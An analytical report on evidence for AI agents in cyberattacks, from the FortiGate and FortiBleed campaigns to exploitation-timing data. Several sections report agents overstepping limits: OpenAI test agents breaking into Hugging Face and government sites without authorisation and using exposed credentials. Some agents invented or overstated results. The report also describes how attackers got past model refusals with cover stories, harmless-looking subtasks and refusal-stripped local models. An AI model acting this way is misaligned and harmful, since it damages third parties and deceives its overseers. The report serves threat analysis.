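The best evidence of an agent acting on its own is a settings file for Claude. According to CyberInsider, the file let Claude run several hacking tools, using passwords stolen from a victim, without asking for permission each time. Coding agents normally ask before running a command.

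The agent had permission to act, and it probably did something, because the server also held folders of task outputs labelled with Claude's name. But the public accounts don't establish which break-ins, if any, it carried out from start to finish. AWS described an operator who struggled whenever a plan went wrong, which suggests that a person was still making many of the decisions. The campaign is best described as a human operation with a heavily automated pipeline and an unknown amount of independent action by an agent.

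Ampcus Cyber's *AI-Powered Hacker Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices Worldwide* reports that an earlier phase of the campaign, in December 2025, used HexStrike AI, the same ready-made collection of hacking tools that somebody later connected to Zenity Labs' decoy. Within weeks the attacker had a purpose-built replacement, despite having only modest skill.

### Where the plans broke down

The attacker mostly failed at anything harder than logging in and running standard tools. The notes on the server list services that were already patched, ports that were closed and exploits that didn't match the victim's operating system version. The final assessment of one victim whose network the attacker did enter described the most important machines as "well-protected", with "no vulnerable exploitation vectors".

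The models had supplied detailed plans with expected success rates and time estimates, and AWS found the commands in them technically accurate. But the attacker couldn't adapt when a network differed from the plan. AWS says the attacker couldn't compile custom exploits or work out why one had failed, and usually moved on to an easier victim. Moving on makes sense, since attacking another badly protected firewall took less effort than attacking a well-protected server.

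It's encouraging that patches and closed ports stopped someone with this much AI help, but that protection may not last. An equally unskilled attacker using one of the models that beat Zero Energy without its safeguards might not have given up at the same points.

### Whether it once took a larger team

AWS thinks that one person or a very small group ran the campaign, and that its scale would previously have required a significantly larger and more skilled team. News reports repeated the claim, including Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026). Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, made a more modest claim that the evidence supports much better. He said in CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* that AI makes certain types of attack more accessible to less sophisticated people.

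The number of firewalls is weak evidence for the stronger claim. Six hundred in 39 days is about 15 a day, a tiny fraction of the rate Mirai reached with a fixed list of passwords. There may also have been fewer than 600 victims, because AWS found clusters of firewalls that seemed to belong to a single large organisation or to a company managing networks for others. One intrusion can also reach hundreds of firewalls at once. *Unit 42 Uncovers PEERSTITCH, a Stealthy FortiGate Implant* (Gott and Westfall, 2026) describes attackers who targeted more than 500 through a known flaw in the system that managed them.

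#### Two earlier FortiGate compromises

Attackers had compromised far more FortiGates before anyone reported AI playing a part. In January 2025, a group calling itself Belsen gave away configuration files and VPN passwords from FortiGates. Censys, which scans the internet for exposed systems, counted 15,469 distinct devices in the leak and found that about a third still had their login pages on the public internet.

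The leaked data was genuine, but Partridge, who looked for copies of the files, explains that somebody had collected it in 2022, after attackers exploited a FortiGate flaw as a zero-day. Fortinet, in an analysis passed on by the Abu Dhabi financial centre ADGM (2025), dates the thefts to before November 2022 and identifies a second flaw, from 2018, as another source of the data. ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022, so a language model is very unlikely to have contributed anything important to the thefts.

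In the second case, Fortinet disclosed in April 2025 that intruders had left a backdoor on firewalls around the world. Mankowski (2025), in *Multiple FortiGate devices compromised with a persistent read-only access*, explains that they entered through three known flaws and planted a link in the file system that survived patching, so they could still read files after the owner installed the update. SC Media's *Toll of symlink backdoor-compromised Fortinet devices increases* reports that the Shadowserver Foundation, which tracks compromised devices, first found 14,000 affected firewalls and then 16,620. The count later passed 17,000, according to ONYPHE's *Symlink backdoor on Fortinet SSL-VPN devices*, which traces the exploited flaws back to at least 2023.

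Both cases involved more than 25 times as many firewalls as the 2026 campaign, which shows that mass compromise of FortiGates didn't require AI. But they aren't a fair test of AWS's claim, because an exploit for a software flaw can work on every unpatched device running the right version, while a guessed password works only where the owner chose a weak one. The backdoored firewalls may also have accumulated over about two years, and nobody knows how many people did the work. Entering internal networks afterwards is the part that takes skill, and neither count measures how many the intruders entered.

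#### A fairer test

A fair comparison would be a group of known size that, without AI, guessed passwords on similar firewalls for about six weeks and then tried to take over the networks behind them. No such case is on record. The closest substitute is the experiment by Yu and colleagues, whose results make it reasonable to think that AI helped the FortiGate attacker do more. But their testers already knew how to break into networks, and the experiment didn't measure how many extra people it would take to match a model's help.

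The attacker's software is better evidence for AWS's claim. The server held programs in several languages for reading configurations, extracting passwords, connecting to VPNs and displaying the results. AWS says this volume and variety would normally point to a well-resourced development team. However, much of the software connected existing free hacking tools, and one competent programmer could probably have written something similar in a few months or bought parts of it from other criminals. AI clearly saved the attacker time and made up for missing skill, but any estimate of how many people it replaced is a guess.

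### FortiBleed

In June 2026, researchers found another exposed server belonging to attackers who were targeting the same firewalls on a much larger scale. The campaign, known as FortiBleed, had been running since at least February. SOCRadar's *Dismantling FortiBleed* (2026) reports that the attackers targeted more than 430,000 firewalls and that 80,553 were identified in their data.

The attackers guessed or reused administrators' passwords. They then used the firewall's built-in diagnostic function to record other people's logins passing through it, much as Salt Typhoon had done on routers. In mid-June they were doing this on more than 19,000 devices. They used rented graphics processors to crack the scrambled passwords, then tried them on the victims' internal systems.

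Estimates of the campaign's scale differ widely. Arctic Wolf put the number of devices for which attackers had working administrator passwords at 30,000 to 75,000. In October, the FBI and Secret Service said that attackers had compromised more than 86,000 devices and that the campaign was continuing (Greig, 2026, *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign*). Attackers with a working password did not necessarily go further into the network. OffSeq's *Inside the FortiBleed Open Directory* found signs of internal compromise at only 918 organisations, although the attackers' files covered 21,632 internet domains.

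According to SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign*, Fortinet said the campaign relied on brute force and passwords stolen in earlier incidents, and involved no new flaw. Those earlier incidents had exploited flaws that let attackers bypass a login, so an owner who patched promptly but never changed the passwords could still be a victim. Censys (2026) adds that some records seem to come from exported configuration files, and that nobody has confirmed how the attackers got them.

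#### What AI did in FortiBleed

In its June report, SOCRadar said only that AI may have assisted the attackers. Its evidence was that they had installed CyberStrike, an AI agent for penetration testing, on their machines, and that the tool's name appeared in the output of their password-recording program. CyberStrike is a different tool from CyberStrikeAI, which researchers linked to one of the addresses in the winter campaign. The attackers still did a lot by hand, moving data between separate tools and cleaning it up.

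A month later, SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) connected the campaign to the ransomware groups INC and Lynx and found that one of their affiliates, known as TOXMAN, used AI heavily. He probably used it to build password-checking programs. He used CyberStrike to test systems for known vulnerabilities and to produce a guide to taking over badly configured FortiGates. He also set 14 agents to search for new flaws in Nextcloud, a file-sharing program. The account behind his agents had spent about $4,550 on models. SOCRadar thought it highly likely that he had found and exploited a Nextcloud zero-day, but it had not confirmed this when it published the report.

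AI contributed to FortiBleed, and agents did some of that work, but it's much less clear that AI explains the campaign's size. The group's tracking spreadsheet lists administrator access to nine firewalls for TOXMAN and 243 for an operator called MET. TOXMAN's colleagues may well have used programs that AI helped him write, in which case his count of nine understates AI's contribution. But the programs that guessed and recorded passwords on thousands of firewalls followed fixed steps, as Mirai did. SOCRadar concludes that AI "supercharged" the group's speed and scale, but doesn't compare results from before and after the group adopted AI.

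SOCRadar first thought a single operator ran FortiBleed, because it had found one chat administrator and one login key. It changed its view because of the spreadsheet, which listed more than 20 people with separate roles for breaking in, writing exploits and deploying ransomware. AWS's estimate that the winter attacker was one person or a very small group also comes from files on an exposed server. If that attacker had colleagues whose files were stored elsewhere, AI replaced fewer people than AWS supposed.

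Most of the targets in the spreadsheet had annual revenues of $5 million to $100 million. SOCRadar describes such small businesses as large enough to own a FortiGate but too small to have a security team. The group had checked about 11,250 firewall login portals, gained administrator access on 409 and taken control of 354 Windows networks. It had encrypted the files of only 12 organisations. It may have planned to encrypt some of the others later, and it could also make money by selling access. But the number of networks it could break into probably no longer limited its income.

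## Other investigated intrusions that used agents

The files from the campaign against 600 FortiGate firewalls don't show which break-ins, if any, an agent carried out by itself. Investigators have said more about what agents did by themselves in several other cases since late 2025. In most of them, a person chose the targets and made the larger decisions, and agents did the technical work between those decisions. Network equipment was less central than in the FortiGate campaign, and some cases didn't involve it at all.

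### Espionage through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that intruders were using its coding agent to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

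The group had built a harness that divided each attack into small jobs, such as testing whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each job on its own looked like ordinary technical work. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were doing defensive tests, and this deception worked long enough to get the campaign started.

People had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords to reach other machines, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and exploring the network behind the server, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

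Anthropic estimates from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Requests peaked at several operations per second, which is too fast for a person but not for a simple script, so the pace is evidence of automation but not of judgement. Anthropic's more useful observation is that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which is consistent with sorting stolen files rather than advising somebody. If a login attempt counts as much as the choice of a target, the Mirai malware automated well over 90% of its attack work in 2016, so the percentage means little without a definition of a unit of work.

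Claude often overstated what it had found and occasionally invented data. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as an important discovery, so the operators had to check its results. Nobody knows whether these errors are why so few of the 30 attacks succeeded, since attacks on large technology companies and governments often fail anyway.

The group mostly used free, standard testing tools. Inside the victims' networks, Claude looked for administrators' interfaces and collected passwords, much as Salt Typhoon's operators did. However, the systems Anthropic lists are mainly databases, internal services and logging systems, not routers. Anthropic names no victims and gives none of the technical traces that other investigators would need to check its account.

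### A company breached in under ten hours

Unit 42 is the threat research arm of Palo Alto Networks, which makes firewalls. In September 2026, Unit 42's *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* described a ransom attack in which the attacker took over a company's network in less than ten hours. The attacker got in through a public API, an interface that lets other programs exchange data with the company's systems.

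Agents then searched the company's source code and found passwords and access keys that developers had written into it. The attacker used some of these to get into the secrets manager, a system that stores credentials for many other systems, and obtained the master administrator's credentials there. The attacker then stole keys to the company's cloud accounts and used the company's AI services, at the company's expense, to support the rest of the attack.

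The attacker didn't need a zero-day. Unit 42 says the impact was comparable to about two weeks' work by several human teams, but it doesn't explain the estimate. The agents were at least eight times as fast if two weeks means ten eight-hour working days, and more than 30 times as fast if it means working around the clock.

The attacker also tried to plant backdoors in the files that define the company's cloud infrastructure, but rules against unapproved changes to those files blocked the attempt. Requiring approval works equally well against fast and slow intruders, as long as they don't control an approver's account.

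Unit 42 mentions no routers or firewalls among the systems the attacker took over. But the secrets manager and the infrastructure files gave, or would have given, control over many other systems in the cloud network from one place, roughly as a management system does for a telephone company's routers. This case is therefore more relevant to management systems than to network devices.

The attacker said during the ransom negotiations that agents did the work. This would be weak evidence by itself, because extortionists gain from seeming formidable. But Unit 42 also found parallel requests to several models, notes that agents had passed to one another, and scripts that appeared to be AI-generated. The attacker also left the victim an 80-page audit of its security that an agent had written. It's fairly safe to conclude that agents did much of the work, although Unit 42 says a person set the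 objectives and made the important decisions.

### Campaigns in the summer of 2026

Unit 42 later found similar methods in more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes intrusions in which agents used standard tools across several kinds of system. *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the victims included government, logistics, manufacturing and education organisations.

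In every campaign, the attackers first used a vulnerable web application to plant a web shell, a small program that lets an outsider run commands on a server. A person gave the agent this access and a goal, such as reaching the payment system. The agent then did the reconnaissance, stole credentials and moved to other machines.

According to Faisal, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds when a person was in control and 1.4 seconds when an agent was, about 17 times shorter. Speed was also one of the signs that revealed the agents, so if Unit 42 used it to decide who was in control, some of the difference comes from that sorting. The agents also worked in bursts. One ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, an average of one every ten or eleven seconds, so it must have paused for long stretches.

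The agents' persistence is more impressive than their speed. One tried five ways to gain higher privileges after earlier attempts failed, and it built its own exploit program on the target when ready-made versions didn't work. The FortiGate attacker couldn't do that in February, even with AI help. In another campaign, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows server and planted web shells in more than 40 places within half an hour. Having that many web shells makes an intruder harder to remove but much easier to notice. Many of the agents also left explanatory notes in their scripts, which make them easier to notice too.

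These campaigns began with web applications rather than network devices, and the agents exploited publicly known flaws. Other attackers have adopted ready-made agent frameworks, as the NCSC also found in Britain. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers attacks with a free framework called Cairn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gives advice on removing intruders who used ARTEX or something similar.

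### Twelve agents and one operator

*BOSSAI*, published in November 2026 by the security and backup company Acronis, described a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 agents. Some built and maintained the operator's systems, and others scanned for vulnerabilities and attacked. They targeted hundreds of organisations in 11 countries, including banks, universities, emergency services and gambling sites. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services providers, with the theft of medical and personal data, but did not confirm that the operator gained control of routers or firewalls.

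Commercial models helped to build the system but repeatedly refused to find or exploit vulnerabilities. Several asked the operator to prove that the work was legal. Chinese commercial models with downloadable weights also refused and lectured the operator on cybercrime law. The operator had to use less capable models that ran on local hardware and had been altered to remove their refusals.

Safeguards hindered this attacker, while GTG-1002 got past them with a cover story and small, harmless-looking tasks. Acronis points out that nobody knows whether a forged authorisation letter would also have got the BOSSAI operator past them. When refusals work, their effect depends on how much worse the altered models are. The best open models trail the closed ones by only months, so refusals may delay an attacker like this one more than they stop them.

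The operator had also told the agents not to ask questions, so they judged some potentially valuable targets, including a Honduran military base, to be out of scope and skipped them. The agents also invented results and produced more output than one person could read. The operator tried to avoid supervising the agents as often as testers supervised their model in *Beyond Automation*, and ended up with hundreds of targets and poor control over what the agents did with them.

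### Three operations against Japan

TrendAI, Trend Micro's enterprise security division, examined three servers that attackers had left exposed. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports that AI had a very different role in each of the three operations. TrendAI has found no evidence that they shared an operator.

The most automated of these intrusions used CyberStrikeAI, the free penetration-testing tool that researchers had earlier linked to the FortiGate campaign. The tool divided the work among 44 agents, from reconnaissance to writing the final report. The number of agents is a poor measure of its strength, because an operator can add another by writing another set of instructions. The tool could also generate fake login pages in Japanese. Over a short period in October 2026, it carried out what TrendAI calls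 "validation activity" against at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan. Validation means checking whether a suspected weakness is real, so these organisations were not necessarily broken into.

The second operation lasted 24 days in August and September. A person led it and used a language model to plan and to write tools faster. The attacker entered a mapping server that still had its default credentials and took land records, Windows credentials and email data. The attacker was also looking for AI servers to use as a cheap source of computing power.

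The third operation is the most relevant to network infrastructure, but it used AI the least, only to help write the tools and scripts. An experienced operator ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026 against edge devices made by Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha. The operator exploited published flaws, abused the devices' management functions and used passwords found in configuration files.

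Several things could explain why this operator didn't hand the attacks over to agents. Someone who already has reliable automation for common devices gains little from a slower, more expensive agent. The campaigns also began in January, when the available models were weaker. The operator may also not have trusted an agent with access to a victim's only VPN gateway.

Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes a campaign in which agents found exposed administrative interfaces, configuration mistakes and weak credentials on their own, and searched public sources during the attack for ways to exploit them. No single catalogued flaw explained the break-ins. The agents mainly made the work faster, since a person with a search engine could have done the same.

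TrendAI's own conclusion is that AI has given attackers a larger workforce, but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors".

### Agents that nobody told to attack

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They used a malicious dataset to make Hugging Face's processing system run their code, then gained higher privileges and moved through the internal network. The company could tell that an AI agent system was responsible but could not identify the model. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents ran on OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released.

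OpenAI had been testing how well its models could find and exploit vulnerabilities. The agents therefore had instructions to hack, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. They carried out about 17,600 actions over five days, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show*. That averages one action every 25 seconds, which is close to the typical gap between a human intruder's commands in Unit 42's campaigns, but a single person couldn't have kept up that pace for five days. Hugging Face said parts of the attack happened at machine speed, so the agents must have been much faster at some times than at others.

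The agents also found credentials that other people had left exposed on the internet and used them to access four accounts on four public services. They relayed their traffic through one account and stored their data in another. Criminals do the same to hide where an attack comes from.

OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible 12 days after the main attack began on 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed at OpenAI on 19 July, and the company found the evidence on 20 July.

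According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, this was the first known case of "an automated agent collective acting offensively without authorization". The intrusion also casts more doubt on the NCSC's forecast that fully automated, advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, because agents crossed a live company's network with no human attacker directing them. The forecast can be defended only by limiting it to attacks that a criminal or state intended, or by arguing that this one was not advanced.

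#### More than 100 notices

OpenAI then reviewed its agents' past activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of what it calls "misaligned agent activity", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI told them that agents may have accessed their systems, so the number isn't a count of confirmed breaches. It could also rise, because OpenAI still had about 50 petabytes of data to search. IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face intrusion was the most serious case OpenAI had found so far.

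Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that four Australian government bodies were among those notified. Kovacs (2026) writes in *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* that in at least one incident in Australia, an agent gained unauthorised access to government information that wasn't public.

Organisations other than OpenAI have also lost control of tests. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky hacky* reports similar incidents with models from Anthropic and Meta. Willison (2026), in *Incident Report*, quotes AISI's finding that agents in its own tests took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 test attempts in late July. AISI said that the attempts on outside organisations failed and that it knew of no real harm. According to Sabin, AI companies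 and researchers are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models exceeded the limits of their tests.

#### Hacking for school statistics

Some agents tried to break into websites during tasks that had nothing to do with security. Transluce, a research organisation that studies AI behaviour, and the security company Corridor found examples in the records of a Portuguese web archive, which agents had used to fetch pages. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June. The agents seem to have been answering a question about the ratio of school counsellors to students who had reported race-related bullying in four states, taken from a public test of web research.

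One of the requests was a crude attempt at SQL injection, in which an attacker adds text to a query so that the database treats it as part of a command. The attempt failed, and the department saw no effect on its services. In the Canadian divorce-records case, 13 of 899 requests to the national archive contained attacks, which also appear to have failed. Canada said there was no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

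Cable and colleagues can see the requests but not the agents' instructions or reasoning, so they must infer what the agents were trying to do. More than 10,000 requests to the Department of Education carried a label beginning with "oai", which suggests a link to OpenAI, although anyone could add such a label. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI. They found no case in these records of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

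Stolen logins, exposed keys and SQL injection are old methods, so only the absence of a human attacker is new. The cost rule assumes that someone weighs a target's value against the cost of attacking it. A database of school statistics has no resale value, so no criminal would have bothered with it, but an agent attacked it while trying to answer a question. The threat of arrest doesn't deter an agent either, though it may make the company that runs the agent more careful.

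Nobody has reported an undirected agent breaking into a router or firewall. It could plausibly happen, because these devices block traffic and an agent might treat the block as another obstacle to get around. The incidents so far have mostly involved websites, databases, online accounts and, at Hugging Face, internal servers.

### How reliable these accounts are

The table sets out the main cases. The last column matters most for judging how much an agent really did alone.

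| Case | Way in | What agents did alone | Speed | Targets | Errors and failures | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage, from Anthropic | Flaws that Claude found in the targets' systems | An estimated 80–90% of tactical work | Several operations a second at peak | About 30, with a handful breached | Overstated and invented results | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
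| Ransom attack, from Unit 42 | Public API | Most technical work after entry | Under 10 hours | One company | Failed to plant backdoors | The victim's systems and the attacker's statements |
| Summer campaigns, from Faisal | Web shells on vulnerable web applications | Reconnaissance, credential theft, lateral movement | Median of 1.4 seconds between commands | More than 10 campaigns | Failed exploits, revealing notes | Commands and scripts from the attacks |
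| BOSSAI, from Acronis | Flaws that agents scanned for | Scanning and attacks with little supervision | No figure | Hundreds in 11 countries, with some breached | Refusals, invented results, missed targets | The operator's own systems |
| CyberStrikeAI, from The Hacker News | Flaws that agents scanned for | Workflow from reconnaissance to report | At least 19 organisations in a short period | At least 19, with no count of breaches | None reported | An exposed server |
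| Hugging Face, from eSecurity Planet | Malicious dataset | The whole intrusion | About 17,600 actions in five days | One company and four outside accounts | Attacked organisations outside the test | OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records |

Most investigators saw only one side of an attack. Anthropic could see what the operators asked Claude to do, but not what they did by hand or with another company's model. Unit 42 saw what happened on the victim's network but had to work out from traces and timing who was in control. The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented because OpenAI had the agents' records and Hugging Face, the victim, had its own. OpenAI also asked the security firm CrowdStrike to check its account, and had two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assess the models' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

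As with the FortiGate campaign, much of the evidence comes from careless attackers. TrendAI found all three operations against Japan on exposed servers. In another case, from July 2026, the agent accidentally published its operator's working files, including target lists and logs of the AI's attacks, which is how Unit 42 found the operation, according to breached.company. A careful operator who slows an agent down and deletes its notes would probably look like an ordinary intruder.

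The published cases can't show how common such attacks are. Security firms write reports about intrusions like the one by 44 agents but rarely about those that used a stolen password, which makes AI attacks look more common than they are. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's threat intelligence director, told reporters in a discussion of the July case that AI attacks were still rare, according to IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*.

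Many of the investigators also sell defences. Palo Alto Networks' *Crossing the Autonomy Threshold* uses the Anthropic case to argue that the company built its product strategy "precisely for this moment". In July, Piazza said on Unit 42's blog that AI-assisted attacks didn't yet require organisations to redesign their defences, and the same post mentioned a hype cycle driven by market demand. By August, according to CyberScoop, Unit 42 was telling reporters that the balance of power had shifted from defenders to attackers. The Hugging Face intrusion had become public in the meantime, so the company may have changed its mind because of new evidence, but the August message is also more likely to help it sell its products.

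The findings may be accurate despite the vendors' commercial interest, but exaggeration is most likely in claims that are hard to check, such as the estimate that human teams would have needed two weeks for a ten-hour breach. Unit 42's finding that agents managed without zero-days is easier to trust because it makes the attackers look less impressive. Acronis's detailed account of refusals, invented results and missed targets is easier to trust for the same reason.

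## Internet-wide measurements of exposure and exploitation

Larger datasets are less selective than published cases, and they can show whether attacks in general have become faster. Several companies catalogue the flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, others scan the internet for exposed devices, and others run honeypots. Few of these datasets record whether an attacker used AI, so they mostly provide indirect evidence of whether AI has made attacks faster. If agents were already speeding up attacks on a large scale, the data should show attackers exploiting more flaws, and sooner after disclosure.

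### How soon attackers exploit a flaw

In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the mean time to exploit was −7 days in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, from VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports a median of 80 days in the first half of 2026, down from 120 days in 2025 (Garrity, 2026). Both figures can be right because they measure different things, even though the first suggests that patches come too late and the second that owners have almost three months to apply them.

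Mandiant times exploitation from the release of the patch, while VulnCheck times it from the publication of the CVE entry, which it uses as a stand-in for the day defenders learn about a flaw. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), Garrity concedes that the reality is more complex. For example, a manufacturer may publish a patch a few days before the CVE entry appears. VulnCheck would count an attack during those days as exploitation before publication, even though owners could already have installed the patch.

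The choice between mean and median matters even more. Suppose attackers start exploiting one flaw 90 days before its patch and four others 5, 10, 15 and 25 days after theirs. The mean is −7 days, the same as Mandiant's, but the median is 10 days, and in four of the five cases owners had a patch before exploitation began. Zero-days have negative times, and a spy group may use one for months before anyone notices, so a few of them can pull the mean below zero. If investigators later found that the first attack had begun 140 days before the patch, the mean would fall to −17 days even though no attacker had become faster.

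Slow cases can raise a mean well above the median. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 days until CISA adds a flaw to the KEV catalogue. That time also depends on how quickly CISA works.

The two companies also include different flaws. Mandiant's 2021–22 figure covers flaws disclosed in those two years, while VulnCheck includes every flaw that attackers first exploited in a given period, however old it is. The breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is more useful than either average.

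| First known exploitation, counted from CVE publication | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| Before publication or on the same day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 4 years after | 209 (24%) | 93 (19%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

Exploitation of vulnerabilities on or before the day they were published became less common in 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) gives a share of 23.6% for 2024, so the 29% in 2025 looks more like a temporary increase than part of a steady rise.

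The second row is the table's best evidence of acceleration. In six months of 2026, attackers first exploited 75 flaws 1 to 31 days after publication, almost as many as in all of 2025. This could be because attackers are using AI to turn advisories and patches into exploits sooner. But a third of the flaws that VulnCheck added in 2026 were in content management systems, which run websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. A change in who reports attacks on plugins could therefore also explain the increase. Garrity counts the first two rows together and finds that early exploitation held steady, at roughly 200 flaws compared with 194 and 196 in earlier periods.

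No catalogue of exploited flaws is complete. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists 495, Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* lists 239, and CISA lists 82. A company that watches more products will find more exploitation, so the trend in its counts may partly reflect the products it has started watching.

#### More flaws, but not many more attacks

The number of published CVEs grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10%. AI-assisted research accounts for some of the new discoveries. Garrity found 1,061 flaws that researchers had credited to AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the overall 1.4% ratio of exploited to published flaws. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its flaw-hunting programme, Project Glasswing. Only 126 had become published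 CVEs, and attackers had exploited one.

Garrity concludes that AI-assisted discovery has been overhyped relative to the evidence. The figures suggest that a surge in discoveries doesn't immediately cause a surge in attacks. But they cover only flaws that were reported and publicly credited to AI, and a criminal who found a flaw with an agent would have no reason to report it or credit the AI. The figures also end in June, before the NCSC noticed the rise in AI-assisted attacks.

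#### A fall that began before capable agents

Mandiant's mean time to exploit was 63 days for 2018–19, 44 days for 2020 and early 2021, and 32 days for 2021–22, according to Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*. For 2023 it was five days. So 58 days of the 70-day fall from the earliest figure to the latest had happened by the end of 2023. Agents can't explain that part, because a model first took over one of AISI's ranges more than two years later. Mandiant doesn't credit AI with much of the rest either, since Kutscher says it doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

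The series also depends heavily on which flaws are counted. According to prog.world's *Zero-day vulnerabilities in real attacks*, Mandiant left 15 flaws with unusually long delays out of the 2023 figure, and including them would have raised the mean from five days to 47. That 42-day difference is larger than the whole fall from 2021–22 to 2025.

Criminals have also become faster by organising themselves better. Some groups specialise in breaking in and then pass the access to others, such as ransomware gangs. Mandiant found that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The hand-off is faster because the first group increasingly installs the second group's malware during the original break-in. Without that explanation, the drop could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI.

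### How attackers get in and how slowly owners patch

Verizon's yearly study of data breaches uses cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. Its *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches. Attackers began 31% of them by exploiting a vulnerability and 13% by abusing stolen or guessed credentials. In the previous edition, credentials were slightly more common, at 22% compared with 20% for vulnerabilities.

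The 13% figure understates the role of passwords because it counts only how attackers first got in. Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that attackers used stolen credentials at some point in 36% of breaches. Among Mandiant's clients, exploits have been the most common way in for six years running and accounted for 32% of intrusions in 2025, so their move to first place is new only in Verizon's data.

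Verizon's data end in the autumn of 2025, before the FortiGate campaigns and before any model had completed a full AISI range, so the rise in exploitation is weak evidence about the agents of 2026. Verizon also examined attackers' use of generative AI in that period and found that most AI-assisted malware did things that existing malware already did. Less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with one known example or none. This supports the view that AI has mostly accelerated old attacks, at least up to late 2025.

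#### Slower patching or more to patch

Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the KEV flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully fix one rose from 32 days to 43. A company that patches 99 of its 100 vulnerable firewalls has not fully fixed the flaw. The typical organisation also had 50% more of these flaws to fix.

Much of Verizon's patching data came from Qualys, which sells vulnerability management. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes more than a billion records, each for one flaw on one machine. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected machines were still vulnerable in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days, while the number of records rose 78% in a year. Abbasi concludes that defenders were working as fast as before but had far more to do.

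Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, because the typical organisation's load grew by only 50%. The longer trend is also less bleak than Abbasi suggests. His totals imply that about 45% of machines were still vulnerable after four weeks in 2022, so owners patched a larger share within four weeks in 2025.

The patching-race calculation, which assumed that half of the devices would be patched in 43 days, therefore overestimated how many would still be vulnerable after the first month. At that rate, 64% of machines would still be vulnerable after 28 days, compared with the 35% Qualys measured. The comparison is inexact because CISA may list a flaw some time after the patch comes out, so the two periods may start on different days. Owners who never patch are still a real concern, as the calculation suggested. In 9% of the Qualys records, about 47 million, the flaw had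 no near-term prospect of a fix.

#### The share for edge devices

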